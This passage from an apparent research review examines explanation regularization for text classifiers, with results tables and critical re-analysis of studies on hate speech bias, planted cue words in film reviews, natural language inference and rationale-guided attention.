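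The same formula can reward reliance on chosen words if their target is 1 instead of 0. Liu and Avci did this with a list of toxic words and raised accuracy considerably when they trained on only 1% or 5% of the comments, but the benefit shrank with more data.

### Group names in hate speech and in the news

A group name can be harmless in one sentence and part of an attack in another. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, therefore wanted BERT to interpret group names in context instead of ignoring them. They trained it on the Gab Hate Corpus (GHC), posts from the social network Gab, and separately on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They picked the words to penalize from those a simple word-counting classifier weighted most heavily, choosing 25 for GHC, including "muslim", "black" and "women", and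 ten for Stormfront.

Their simpler attribution method is occlusion, which masks a word and measures how much the hate score changes. The other, sampling and occlusion (SOC), also replaces the neighboring words with alternatives from a language model and averages the change:

φ(*w*) = average of [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*)],

where *s* is the score for hate minus the score for non-hate. Suppose "black" raises the score by 2 in hostile surroundings and lowers it by 2 in neutral ones. Occlusion penalizes both effects. If SOC samples both kinds of surroundings equally often, the average is zero and there is no penalty, so the classifier can still use the word in combination with others.

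To test for false alarms, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the listed groups and assumed that none contained hate speech except in quotations. The table shows averages over ten runs for classifiers trained on GHC.

| Training on GHC | F1, GHC (ID) | Accuracy, news articles (OOD) | F1, Stormfront (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.91 | 77.79 | 42.84 |
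| Group names deleted | 63.44 | 89.78 | 39.10 |
| Occlusion penalty, λ = 0.1 | 64.14 | 89.43 | 40.60 |
| SOC penalty, λ = 0.1 | 69.52 | 83.16 | 41.88 |
| SOC penalty, λ = 1 | 66.67 | 90.06 | 39.20 |

The stronger SOC penalty cut false alarms on news articles from 22% to 10%, a drop too large to be due to chance. The loss in ID performance was small and uncertain. Deleting the group names from the training and test texts reduced false alarms on the news equally well, but the classifier then found only 60% of the hateful GHC posts, compared with 69% under the stronger SOC penalty. So group names carry useful information, and the penalty preserved more of it than deletion did.

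However, a classifier that never predicted hate speech would score 100% on the news articles. The last column, which Kennedy and colleagues report only in an appendix, tests the detection of hate speech from another source. All four alternatives did worse than ordinary training on this test, and the versions with the highest accuracy on news had the lowest F1. The stronger SOC penalty lowered F1 by 3.64 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. A group name may be a misleading cue in a newspaper but a useful one on a second extremist forum, so whether the penalty helps depends on where the classifier will be used.

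The results differed for classifiers trained on Stormfront. Their accuracy on news was already 92.29% and rose to 95.40% with the stronger SOC penalty. Their F1 on GHC rose from 53.80 to 56.82, a gain that could be due to chance.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiment with the original code. After training on GHC, the weaker SOC penalty raised accuracy on news from 70.48% to 74.56%. After training on Stormfront, the stronger SOC penalty lowered it from 91.87% to 90.86%, although they write that they reproduced the improvement. Both changes are smaller than one standard deviation. With GHC, the occlusion penalty had a far clearer effect, raising accuracy on news to 90.23% while F1 fell from 60.14 to 56.45.

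*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) reports that occlusion again reduced bias with RoBERTa. The false-positive gap on artificial sentences fell from 20.01 to 4.2 for models trained on GHC and from 11.51 to 3.80 for those trained on Stormfront. The size of the gap depends on the number of terms, so figures from different studies aren't comparable. In-distribution F1 fell from 49.60 to 43.37 on GHC and from 53.74 to 51.53 on Stormfront. With only half of GHC used for training, F1 didn't fall, but it was just 37.91 without occlusion.

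The approach worked less well for biases that are harder to list. Jin and colleagues penalized the words most common in African American English to stop a classifier from flagging harmless tweets in that dialect, but accuracy on such tweets fell from 78.77% to 76.61%. They also found the penalty ineffective against gender bias. The word list may have failed to capture the dialect because dialects also differ in grammar and spelling.

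### Planted words in film reviews

The true cue is known exactly if researchers plant it themselves. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, did this with the SST film reviews and an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time. They made three versions of the training set:

- They inserted "text" into every positive review and "video" into every negative one.
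- They changed "the" and "a", where these occurred, so that each appeared in only one class. This affected 27% of the reviews.
- They did the same with "he" and "she", which affected about 2%.

The attribution method, contextual decomposition, splits the signal at each layer into a part that comes from the chosen words and a part that comes from the rest. The two parts add up to the network's output, and the penalty is the absolute size of the chosen words' part. Because the calculation runs forward through the network, training doesn't need to differentiate twice.

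| Planted words | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "text" / "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" / "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "he" / "she" (only test reviews with these words) | 64.2% | 78.0% |

All these scores are OOD results because the test reviews lack the planted pattern. The gains are much larger than the variation between runs. Rieger and colleagues do not report ID scores, which would come from reviews with the pattern. They also do not report a score for an LSTM trained on unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how much of the damage the penalty repaired.

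They also don't try deleting the planted words. In their experiment on skin-cancer images, where colored patches appeared only in pictures of harmless lesions, leaving out the training images with patches did almost as well as the penalty. It gave an F1 of 0.58 on the full test set, compared with 0.60 for the penalty and 0.56 for ordinary training. A penalty is more attractive when the cue appears in so many texts that leaving them out would waste data, and when deleting the cue would also remove useful information.

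Contextual decomposition is hard to use with transformers. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that the method needs separate rules for each type of layer, which may rule out attention-based networks.

### Marking every other word as important

Joshi and colleagues covered hate speech in the appendix to ER-Test, but they changed the penalty by marking group names 0 and all other words 1. Their loss therefore pushes up the score of every other word, including words like "the", instead of leaving those scores unconstrained.

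They trained on Stormfront with input×gradient and tested on GHC and on HatEval, a collection of tweets. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the false-positive gap.

| Training | Stormfront (ID) | HatEval (OOD) | GHC (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.50 / 1.11 | 63.68 / 1.64 | 89.43 / 1.09 |
| Squared error | 89.46 / 2.18 | 64.30 / 1.99 | 88.19 / 1.50 |
| Absolute error | 89.59 / 1.39 | 63.30 / 1.80 | 88.07 / 1.43 |
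| Huber loss | 89.50 / 1.90 | 64.85 / 2.11 | 87.77 / 1.84 |
| Cross-entropy | 89.42 / 1.87 | 63.54 / 1.87 | 88.99 / 1.36 |
| Order loss | 89.21 / 0.56 | 64.46 / 0.92 | 92.84 / 0.59 |

Four of the five penalties increased the gap on all three datasets. Only order loss reduced it, and only order loss raised accuracy on GHC. The difference is probably due to how the words are marked. In a sentence of 20 words with one group name, 19 of the 20 terms in the absolute error concern the other words, so the group name contributes little to the penalty. Order loss requires only that the other words score at least as high as the group name, which is much closer to the original aim.

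Joshi and colleagues call the smaller gap significant, but recalculating from their three-run averages supports this only for GHC, not for Stormfront or HatEval. The gap could also have shrunk because the classifier predicted hate speech less often, since a classifier that seldom predicts it has false-positive rates near zero for every group. Accuracy wouldn't reveal this. In the Stormfront test set of Kennedy and colleagues, for instance, 87.7% of the sentences are not hateful, so a classifier that never predicted hate speech would score nearly as well as those in the table. Joshi and colleagues don't report how much of the hate speech each classifier found.

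### Low attributions and remaining influence

A penalty can lower a word's attribution without removing the word's influence. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers deliberately trained models to give sensitive features low attributions, which masked biased predictions. This is harder to do with occlusion than with attention, because occlusion measures how the output changes when the word is missing. Liu and Avci also compare predictions, not attributions, on their artificial sentences, so their results are evidence that identity terms lost influence.

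Even if a word has no influence, other words can carry the same information. Rieger and colleagues use COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, to illustrate this problem. An ordinary network wrongly recommended jail for 47% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 44% and 23%, since other features, such as age, also differ between the groups. The rates fell to 39% and 20% when the researchers reversed their penalty to make the network give race *more* importance.

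A text classifier penalized for relying on "muslim" could rely on "mosques" instead. Kennedy and colleagues found some evidence against this. After training with the penalty, "mosques" and "muhammad" fell 260 and 635 places in the ranking of words by importance, though neither was on the list of penalized words. But the ranking uses SOC, the same method that guided the training, so it is not an independent check.

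Wang and colleagues tested the penalty with several attribution methods on online comments that mention race, gender or religion. For one measure, they swapped the group named in a comment, for example "black" for "white", and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. The penalty reduced this change for race. It also narrowed the differences between groups in the share of toxic comments missed, for all three kinds of bias, mostly with little loss of accuracy. These are in-distribution results. Wang and colleagues also chose a separate penalty weight for each fairness measure, so the improvements don't all come from one classifier.

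They then checked whether attributions could still reveal the bias that remained in BERT. For each comment, they compared the attribution of the group word with the effect of swapping the group. In ordinarily trained classifiers, the better attribution methods gave higher scores where swapping had a larger effect. After training with a penalty, this relationship weakened greatly for attention, especially when attention had guided the training. It persisted for occlusion and for most methods that measure the overall size of a word's gradient. A developer who checks such a classifier only with attention could therefore miss bias that occlusion would reveal.

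## How results differ between tasks and between models

In natural language inference, Joshi and colleagues measured gains of up to 9 points on MNLI, but their ordinary classifier had a macro F1 of only 46 on that dataset. Stacey and colleagues measured gains of just under one point over a BERT classifier with about 72% accuracy on MNLI. They trained each version with 25 random seeds, enough to tell even small gains from chance.

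### Natural language inference

One study trained BERT on SNLI, using the 550,152 sentence pairs for which *e-SNLI* collected explanations. A squared-error penalty pulled the model's last-layer attention towards the words that annotators had highlighted or used in their written reasons. The form of the explanation made little difference on held-out SNLI pairs, where the penalty improved on ordinary training by 0.46 points with the written reasons, 0.52 with the highlights and 0.57 with the average of the two.

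BERT's last layer has twelve attention heads. To decide which to guide, Stacey and colleagues first applied the penalty to one head at a time and ranked the heads by the results. They then guided the top one, three, six, nine or all twelve, with five seeds for each number. Guiding three heads worked best, though guiding all twelve also beat ordinary training. Their explanation is that heads have different functions, and pushing every head towards the same words interferes with some of those functions. Ranking heads one by one can miss a better combination, but trying every combination would have taken far too long.

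Besides MNLI, they used three test sets designed to be difficult:

- SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the second sentence. Such a classifier often guesses correctly on other pairs, because the wording of the second sentence can give away the label.
- HANS contains pairs on which common grammatical shortcuts fail, such as assuming that a sentence follows from any other sentence with the same words.
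- ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to be difficult for a model, with several sentences in place of the first one.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of ordinary BERT's errors that the penalty removed.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | With penalty | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 | 3.9% |
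| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 | 3.8% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 | 3.1% |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 | 3.3% |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 | none |

The gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and both parts of MNLI remain significant after a correction for testing several datasets. The gain on HANS is the largest, but it is not significant after the correction. Accuracy on HANS varies greatly from seed to seed, as McCoy and colleagues found with their 100 BERT classifiers. The ANLI result is weak evidence because both versions did worse than random guessing among three labels.

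ID accuracy therefore rose along with OOD accuracy. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the explanations help most on the hardest SNLI pairs, where the gain was twice as large. But BERT also makes twice as many errors on those pairs, and the penalty removed the same share of them. The shares for MNLI and HANS are only slightly smaller or about equal. This looks more like a classifier that is a little better everywhere than like one that has shed the cues peculiar to SNLI. (SNLI-hard is also part of the ordinary SNLI test set, so it is OOD only in the sense that someone selected it for difficulty.)

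Higher ID accuracy doesn't always come with higher OOD accuracy. Stacey and colleagues rebuilt LIREx, an earlier pipeline of four models that generates written explanations and uses them to classify. LIREx raised accuracy by 1.02 points on SNLI (ID) but lowered it by 0.85 on MNLI (OOD). Stacey and colleagues also tested the penalty of Pruthi and colleagues, which averages all the attention heads and uses KL divergence. It raised accuracy by only 0.22 points on SNLI but by 0.87 on MNLI, almost exactly as much as their own method did on MNLI. Selecting heads carefully therefore seems to have helped on SNLI but made no difference on MNLI.

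With the penalty on all twelve heads, BERT's CLS token gave 51% of its last-layer attention to the first sentence and the separator after it, up from 23% in ordinary BERT. Stacey and colleagues suggest that this shift explains the gain on SNLI-hard, where a classifier has to compare the two sentences. A shift in the last layer was expected, since the loss trained those weights directly. The layer below is more informative because no penalty applied to it. Its share for the first sentence rose from 31% to 55% when only three heads in the last layer were guided.

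ID accuracy rose from 92.59% to 92.69% with DeBERTa, a stronger model with 409 million parameters in the guided version. The gain is statistically significant but only a quarter of BERT's. Stacey and colleagues point out that DeBERTa had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, since DeBERTa still made about three quarters as many errors as BERT. The penalty removed 1.3% of DeBERTa's errors and 3.9% of BERT's. Stacey and colleagues report OOD results only for BERT.

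### Four models and fourteen task variants

Because these results come from one task, they can't show whether the method works equally well elsewhere. Kamp and colleagues applied the same loss to six datasets, which they divided into 14 variants:

- AURC-8, sentences that do or do not contain an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. One variant tests on the training topics and another on new topics.
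- SST, the film-review sentences.
- *HateXplain* (2020), a collection of social-media posts that annotators labeled normal, offensive or hateful and in which they highlighted their reasons. The two variants merge the highlights differently.
- e-SNLI.
- Eight variants made from two datasets for grammatical phrases and names. The classifier decides whether a sentence contains, for example, the name of a person, and the rationale is the name itself.

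They trained four models of similar size with three seeds each. BERT and ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, let every token attend to the whole text, while Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The penalty was binary cross-entropy on last-layer attention, added unweighted to the classification loss.

Kamp and colleagues report the F1 with regularization divided by the F1 without it, so a ratio of 1.05 means a 5% gain. They call a gain consistent if a 95% interval for the ratio lies above 1. They computed the interval by repeatedly drawing three runs, with replacement, from their three.

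| Model | Parameters | Attention | Variants with an average gain | Consistent among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | both directions | 6 of 14 | 83% |
| Pythia | 160 million | left to right | 7 of 14 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 149 million | both directions | 8 of 14 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | left to right | 6 of 14 | 0% |

These percentages leave out the losses. Of all 56 intervals, 11 lie wholly above 1 (including one for a ratio that rounds to 1.00), 6 lie wholly below it and 39 include it. Kamp and colleagues advise caution because three runs is a small sample, and a rough calculation supports them. If regularization had no effect, about five of the 56 intervals would still lie wholly above 1 and about five wholly below it. There are therefore about as many losses as chance would produce, and about twice as many gains.

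The next table gives the F1 of the ordinary classifier, followed by the ratio, for the variants other than phrases and names.

| Variant | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, same topics | 0.808 / 1.01 | 0.741 / 0.93 | 0.733 / 1.01 | 0.677 / 0.99 |
| Arguments, new topics (OOD) | 0.692 / 1.14 | 0.712 / 0.93 | 0.702 / 0.97 | 0.674 / 0.97 |
| SST | 0.898 / 1.00 | 0.864 / 1.00 | 0.748 / 1.03 | 0.676 / 1.00 |
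| HateXplain, union | 0.660 / 1.01 | 0.582 / 1.07 | 0.499 / 1.22 | 0.542 / 1.02 |
| HateXplain, intersection | 0.673 / 0.99 | 0.621 / 1.03 | 0.547 / 1.14 | 0.541 / 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 0.894 / 1.00 | 0.860 / 1.00 | 0.807 / 0.98 | 0.706 / 0.99 |

BERT seems to gain nothing on e-SNLI, but this doesn't contradict the 0.40-point gain that Stacey and colleagues found. That gain corresponds to a ratio of about 1.004, well inside Kamp and colleagues' interval of 0.995 to 1.012, and three seeds are too few to detect it.

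The largest ratio, 1.22, was for ModernBERT on HateXplain. Its F1 rose from 0.499 to about 0.61, still below ordinary BERT's. ModernBERT also did far worse than BERT on SST, although it is the newer model. Kamp and colleagues kept mostly to default training settings, which apparently suited BERT best. Part of ModernBERT's gain on HateXplain may therefore come from making up for poor training. The same doubt applies to Joshi and colleagues' results on MNLI.

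Kamp and colleagues also expected the penalty to make repeated runs agree more often about individual texts. Agreement rose in ten variants for BERT and eight for Pythia, but fell noticeably in some other Pythia variants. These results weakly support the idea, suggested by Joshi and colleagues' film-review scores, that regularization prevents occasional bad runs.

### Arguments about new topics

Argument detection on new topics is the only one of the 14 variants that tests OOD data. BERT's ratio there is 1.14, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.18, compared with 1.01 on the training topics. When the topics changed, BERT lost almost 12 points of F1 without the penalty and about 3 points with it. The large OOD gain and negligible ID gain match what the hypothesis behind explanation regularization predicts.

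On new topics, the other three models did worse with the penalty, though all three intervals include 1. BERT's performance also dropped the most when the topic changed. It was clearly the best of the four ordinary classifiers on the training topics but fell behind Pythia and ModernBERT on new ones. It may have relied more on the vocabulary of particular topics and so had more to gain from guidance.

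It is less clear why the rationales should provide that guidance. In this dataset they are whole stretches of text that contain an argument, and they cover 41% of the words on average. An argument about the minimum wage usually mentions wages or jobs, so the rationales don't steer BERT away from the topic. They may instead lead it to use the whole argument rather than a few striking words, but Kamp and colleagues didn't test this.

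### Merging several people's highlights

For HateXplain, Kamp and colleagues compared two ways of merging the annotators' highlights. The union keeps every word that any annotator highlighted, and the intersection keeps only the words that all of them highlighted. The union has the higher ratio for BERT, Pythia and ModernBERT, and the researchers conclude that words highlighted by only some annotators are useful to the classifier.

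The ordinary classifiers cast doubt on this. They never see the highlights, so they should score the same in both variants apart from chance. Yet ordinary ModernBERT scored 0.499 in one and 0.547 in the other, and Pythia 0.582 and 0.621. Multiplying each baseline by its ratio gives the F1 that the regularized classifiers reached:

| Highlights | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
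| Union | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Intersection | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The union has no advantage here. Its better ratios come from weaker baselines, and the difference between those baselines is chance.

*Disagreeing Rationales* compares similar options with a different penalty and finds the union of annotators' highlights worse. On HateXplain, F1 was 0.682 with the words a majority had highlighted and 0.662 with the union. On HateBRXplain, a set of Instagram comments in Brazilian Portuguese, F1 was 0.906 with the majority and 0.897 with the union. The union results come from a single seed, while the majority result on HateXplain matches a five-seed average from earlier work. The standard deviation in that work was 0.010, so a difference of 0.020 is suggestive at most. Together, the two studies give no good reason to prefer either way of merging highlights.

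### Predicting which tasks will benefit

A developer would like to know before training whether a set of rationales is worth using. Kamp and colleagues tested one candidate, sufficiency, which compares an ordinary classifier's confidence in the correct label with and without the rest of the text:

sufficiency = *p*(label | whole text) − *p*(label | rationale alone)

For the film review with "the greatest family-oriented", the value is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A value near or below zero means that the rationale alone supports the label about as well as the whole text, or better. Kamp and colleagues expected regularization to help most on datasets with low values. Across their six datasets, the correlation for BERT was in the expected direction (−0.49), but with so few datasets it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33). For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent.

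Within datasets, the relationship tended to be reversed, with classifiers more often right about texts with high sufficiency values. In argument detection on new topics, BERT was always right when the value exceeded 0.5 and always wrong when it was below −0.5. For the ordinary classifier, this follows from the formula. With two labels, the difference can exceed 0.5 only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 when it reads the whole text, in which case it chooses that label. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the rationales.

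Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mainly reflects how the rationale interacts with the surrounding text, and that it is a poor guide for deciding what to train on. They also found no relation between sufficiency and how well a model could learn to find the rationale words.

### Hate speech

In hate speech detection, regularization can make a model's explanations match human highlights much more closely while changing the classification very little. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* introduced Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which applies a squared-error penalty with a weight of 10 to one attention head in a middle layer of BERT. The penalty applies only to offensive and hateful posts.

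The table shows results on HateXplain. The overlap score compares the words with the highest attention to the words in the human rationale, and counts a match when more than half of all the words in the two sets appear in both. The subgroup score is an AUC that measures how well the classifier separates toxic posts from normal ones among posts that mention an identity group.

| Classifier | F1 | Overlap | Subgroup score |
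|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, earlier work | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.762 |
| BERT with guided attention, earlier work | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.807 |
| SRA's BERT without the penalty | 0.671 | 0.019 | 0.717 |
| SRA | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.714 |

SRA has by far the highest overlap but a lower subgroup score than ordinary BERT in the earlier work. The penalty does not seem to have made the classifier less fair, because SRA's own BERT had almost the same subgroup score without it. The lower score must come from another difference between the studies, such as the training settings or how the score was computed. In Portuguese, however, the subgroup score fell with stronger penalties, from 0.920 at a weight of 0.05 to 0.869 at a weight of 20.

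F1 hardly depends on the penalty either. As the penalty weight rose from 0 to 100, F1 fluctuated between 0.669 and 0.694, while the overlap rose from 0.019 to 0.572. The earlier BERT with guided attention had a slightly better F1 than ordinary BERT but no better overlap. On this dataset, then, a closer match with the rationales does not accompany better classification.

SRA's design may explain part of this. The penalty acts on only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, so the classifier can satisfy it without changing how the others work. The choice of head also made no real difference to the overlap, which was between 0.528 and 0.551 for every head in the same layer. This suggests that almost any head can learn to attend to the rationale, whatever it contributes to the decision.

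Doubtful labels may also hide improvements. Two researchers reviewed the 597 test posts where SRA disagreed with HateXplain's labels and judged 335 of them problematic. Removing those posts raised SRA's F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. Removing only posts counted as errors is bound to raise the score, so the increase isn't evidence for SRA. But if a sixth of the test labels are questionable, a one-point gain is hard to interpret.

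*Disagreeing Rationales* retrained SRA with other targets, including randomly sampled tokens. The random-token version reached an F1 of 0.659 on HateXplain and 0.904 on the Portuguese comments, compared with 0.682 and 0.906 for the version trained on the majority's highlights. However, its overlap score on HateXplain was slightly higher, at 0.557 against 0.539. A classifier trained on arbitrary tokens shouldn't match human rationales that well, so the sample may have come from words that annotators had highlighted, in which case it is not a true random-token control.

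Other versions kept the annotators' disagreement in their training targets, which gave each word a weight between 0 and 1 and each post a share for every label instead of a single label. Two of these versions had F1 scores of 0.678 and 0.673, about the same as before. They did better on measures of how well a classifier predicts the way annotators divide between labels. Since the labels and the rationales changed together, the improvement may come from the labels alone.

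Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, tested a related design with RoBERTa. They added an output layer that learns to predict the highlighted words, but did not penalize the classifier's own attributions. This raised F1 on HateXplain from 0.724 to 0.732. In the paper's main results, however, ordinary RoBERTa scores 0.691 on the same task. The unexplained difference between 0.691 and 0.724 is about four times the gain from the added layer.

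None of these hate speech studies tests its classifiers on posts from another source. SRA covers two languages, but each has its own training and test data, so both tests are ID. The OOD evidence from Kennedy and colleagues and from Joshi and colleagues concerns lists of group names that a classifier should not rely on, a different kind of guidance from highlighted reasons.

### Possible reasons for the differences

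The density of the rationales, or the share of words they mark, ranges from 1% to 46% across Kamp and colleagues' datasets and doesn't predict the benefit. SST has the densest rationales but shows almost no gain, while BERT gains the most on argument detection, where the rationales are nearly as dense. BERT also gained 3% on the dataset of single-particle phrases, such as "up" in "give up", where only about 1% of words are marked.

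The share of tokens marked changes the strength of an untuned penalty. For a 25-token text with evenly spread attention, binary cross-entropy averaged over the tokens is about 1.34 if 41% of them are marked, as in argument detection, and about 0.07 if 1% are marked, as in the phrase data. At the start of training, the penalty would outweigh the classification loss in argument detection but add very little to it in the phrase data. Kamp and colleagues always added the two losses without weighting them, so some of their differences between tasks may be due to penalty strength. Stacey and colleagues tuned λ for each model and obtained a small but reliable gain, though they also used a different penalty and many more seeds.

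Kamp and colleagues expected the direction of attention to matter, because a left-to-right model can't look ahead to a rationale word that comes later. BERT's results fit this expectation, as does GPT-Neo's lack of consistent gains. ModernBERT's results don't fit, because it attends in both directions but a smaller share of its gains was consistent than of those of Pythia, a left-to-right model. The two left-to-right models also differ from the other two in their pre-training, and two models of each kind are too few to separate the effects of attention direction and pre-training.

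Training set size is a better-supported explanation. Pruthi and colleagues' ID gain on film reviews roughly halved when the training set doubled, and Stacey and colleagues gained only 0.4 points with about 550,000 pairs. These tasks differ, so size may not be the only cause. Size also can't explain BERT's results in argument detection, where the two variants have training sets of 4,193 and 4,000 sentences but gains of 1% and 14%. The most obvious difference between the variants is whether the test topics are new.

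### Larger models

No published study appears to have tested explanation regularization with human rationales on OOD data in a model with more than one billion parameters. The largest model in the experiments described here is Stacey and colleagues' DeBERTa, which has 409 million parameters, and its reported gain is on in-distribution data. *Disagreeing Rationales* uses only BERT models, to allow comparison with earlier methods, and leaves large language models to future work.

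The closest experiment above that size is in *IvRA*, where Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024) used added loss terms to train the attention of several language models, including the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-7b. They wanted the attention to meet general criteria for a good explanation, such as whether it helps someone predict the model's output, and did not aim to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data using human highlights. Kamp and colleagues also cite work that improved Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, by adding explanations to its prompt without changing the training loss.

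Results from the smaller models only hint at what to expect from large language models. The ID gain shrank from BERT to DeBERTa by more than the reduced room for improvement would explain, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend. Pythia and GPT-Neo process text from left to right, as most large language models do. On arguments about new topics, their average F1 was 7% and 3% lower, respectively, with the penalty than without it, although neither loss was consistent across runs.

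## Whether the trained classifier relies more on the rationale words

Explanation regularization is meant to make the classifier rely more on the words people marked, which should make it more accurate on unfamiliar data. Ferreira and colleagues tested both steps in sentiment analysis. They found that ordinary training hardly changes which words the classifier relies on, and that forcing it to rely on the marked words lowers its accuracy. However, they observed this drop under an extreme form of training and did not test moderate reliance.

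### Guiding with one method and checking with others

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird-RoBERTa, the same base model Joshi and colleagues used, on 6,920 SST sentences. They added a penalty on the absolute error between SST's derived rationales and one of three attributions: last-layer attention, attention rollout or input×gradient. They trained each version with 15 seeds and tested it on Movies, Yelp, IMDb film reviews and Amazon reviews of films and television.

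Training an attribution to match the rationales will usually improve the match, whether or not the classifier relies more on the rationale words. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also computed attributions with methods not used in the loss. If the classifier does rely more on the rationale words, these non-guided attributions should also shift towards them.

Two of the non-guided methods, ALTI and DecompX, cover more of the network's calculations than rollout does. In each layer, ALTI estimates how much each position contributes to the attention output, using both its attention weight and the information it passes on. It then combines the layers much as rollout does. DecompX splits the representation at each position into one part per input token and tracks these parts through all the layers, including the feed-forward calculations that ALTI leaves out. ALTI and DecompX were the most faithful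 of the methods compared on held-out SST sentences, but this check covered only ordinarily trained classifiers.

The main measure of plausibility was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Suppose the scores for "I hate this movie" are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and only "hate" is marked. "Hate" scores higher than two of the three other words, so the AUC is 66.7%. Random scores give 50% on average. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a change in reliance that doesn't alter the order. In this example, it would stay at 66.7% if the score for "hate" rose to 0.39, but would jump to 100% at 0.41.

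### Small gains on unfamiliar reviews

The table gives macro F1 with its standard deviation across seeds. The penalty weight λ was 1 in all the guided versions.

| Training | SST (ID) | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.36 ± 0.48 | 91.01 ± 4.38 | 94.41 ± 0.99 | 91.20 ± 1.63 | 83.89 ± 0.89 |
| Attention | 94.33 ± 0.72 | 93.10 ± 2.44 | 95.09 ± 0.44 | 91.87 ± 1.10 | 84.10 ± 0.56 |
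| Rollout | 94.09 ± 0.82 | 92.72 ± 2.71 | 94.77 ± 0.66 | 91.88 ± 0.99 | 84.15 ± 0.47 |
| Input×gradient | 94.13 ± 0.56 | 91.11 ± 3.37 | 94.72 ± 0.54 | 91.30 ± 1.44 | 84.29 ± 0.92 |

All twelve OOD averages are higher than those of ordinary training, but they are all compared with the same 15 ordinary classifiers, so the comparisons aren't independent. With attention, Welch's t-test gives a one-sided *p* of about 0.01 for the gain on Yelp and 0.06 for the larger but noisier gain on Movies. With input×gradient, the gain on Movies was only 0.10 points. Joshi and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.67 points with the same base model, attribution method and type of penalty, using three seeds.

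Part of the improvement came from fewer bad runs. The spread between seeds on Movies and Yelp fell by about half with attention, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that one merit of the method is that it less often produces a classifier that generalizes poorly. There were signs of this in Joshi and colleagues' results, but they used three seeds, which is much weaker evidence than Ferreira and colleagues' fifteen.

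The training settings may also have contributed. After tuning, the ordinary classifiers used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00003, while those guided by attention used 0.00002, and smaller steps can make training more stable. This explanation seems unlikely because the input×gradient classifiers also used the lower rate and barely improved on Movies, but only an ordinary classifier trained with the same settings could rule it out.

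### Meeting the penalty in the top layer

Guiding the classifier's attention made attention far more plausible but did not do the same for the other attributions. The table gives the average AUC, in percent, on held-out SST sentences.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input×gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Guided by attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
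| Guided by rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Guided by input×gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |

Attention's AUC rose by 43 points, ALTI's by 5.5 and DecompX's by 0.3. ALTI's rise is too large to be explained by variation between seeds, but ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention weights, so its AUC should rise somewhat even if nothing else in the network changes. On 50 Yelp reviews for which Ferreira and colleagues prepared rationales, ALTI's AUC rose by only 1.2 points and DecompX's fell by 1.0.

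They also looked at each layer separately and found that guidance by attention made the attributions more plausible only in the top layer. They concluded that the network satisfied the penalty there while still using words outside the rationale in the layers below.

A transformer's top-layer attention can match the rationale while its prediction depends on other words, because each layer adds the result of its attention to the representation it received. Suppose a negative review contains both "hate", which is the rationale, and "Spielberg". The lower layers may already have put information about "Spielberg" into the CLS representation, where it adds 2 points to the score for "positive". In the top layer, CLS gives all its attention to "hate", which subtracts 0.5. The penalty is zero because the attention matches the rationale perfectly, but the total is still 1.5 points in favor of "positive",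 so the classifier gets the review wrong.

In Stacey and colleagues' experiments on natural language inference, guiding the top layer also made the layer below attend more to the first sentence. But they measured how attention was divided between the two sentences, not how much went to rationale words. Guidance may therefore affect lower layers without increasing reliance on those words.

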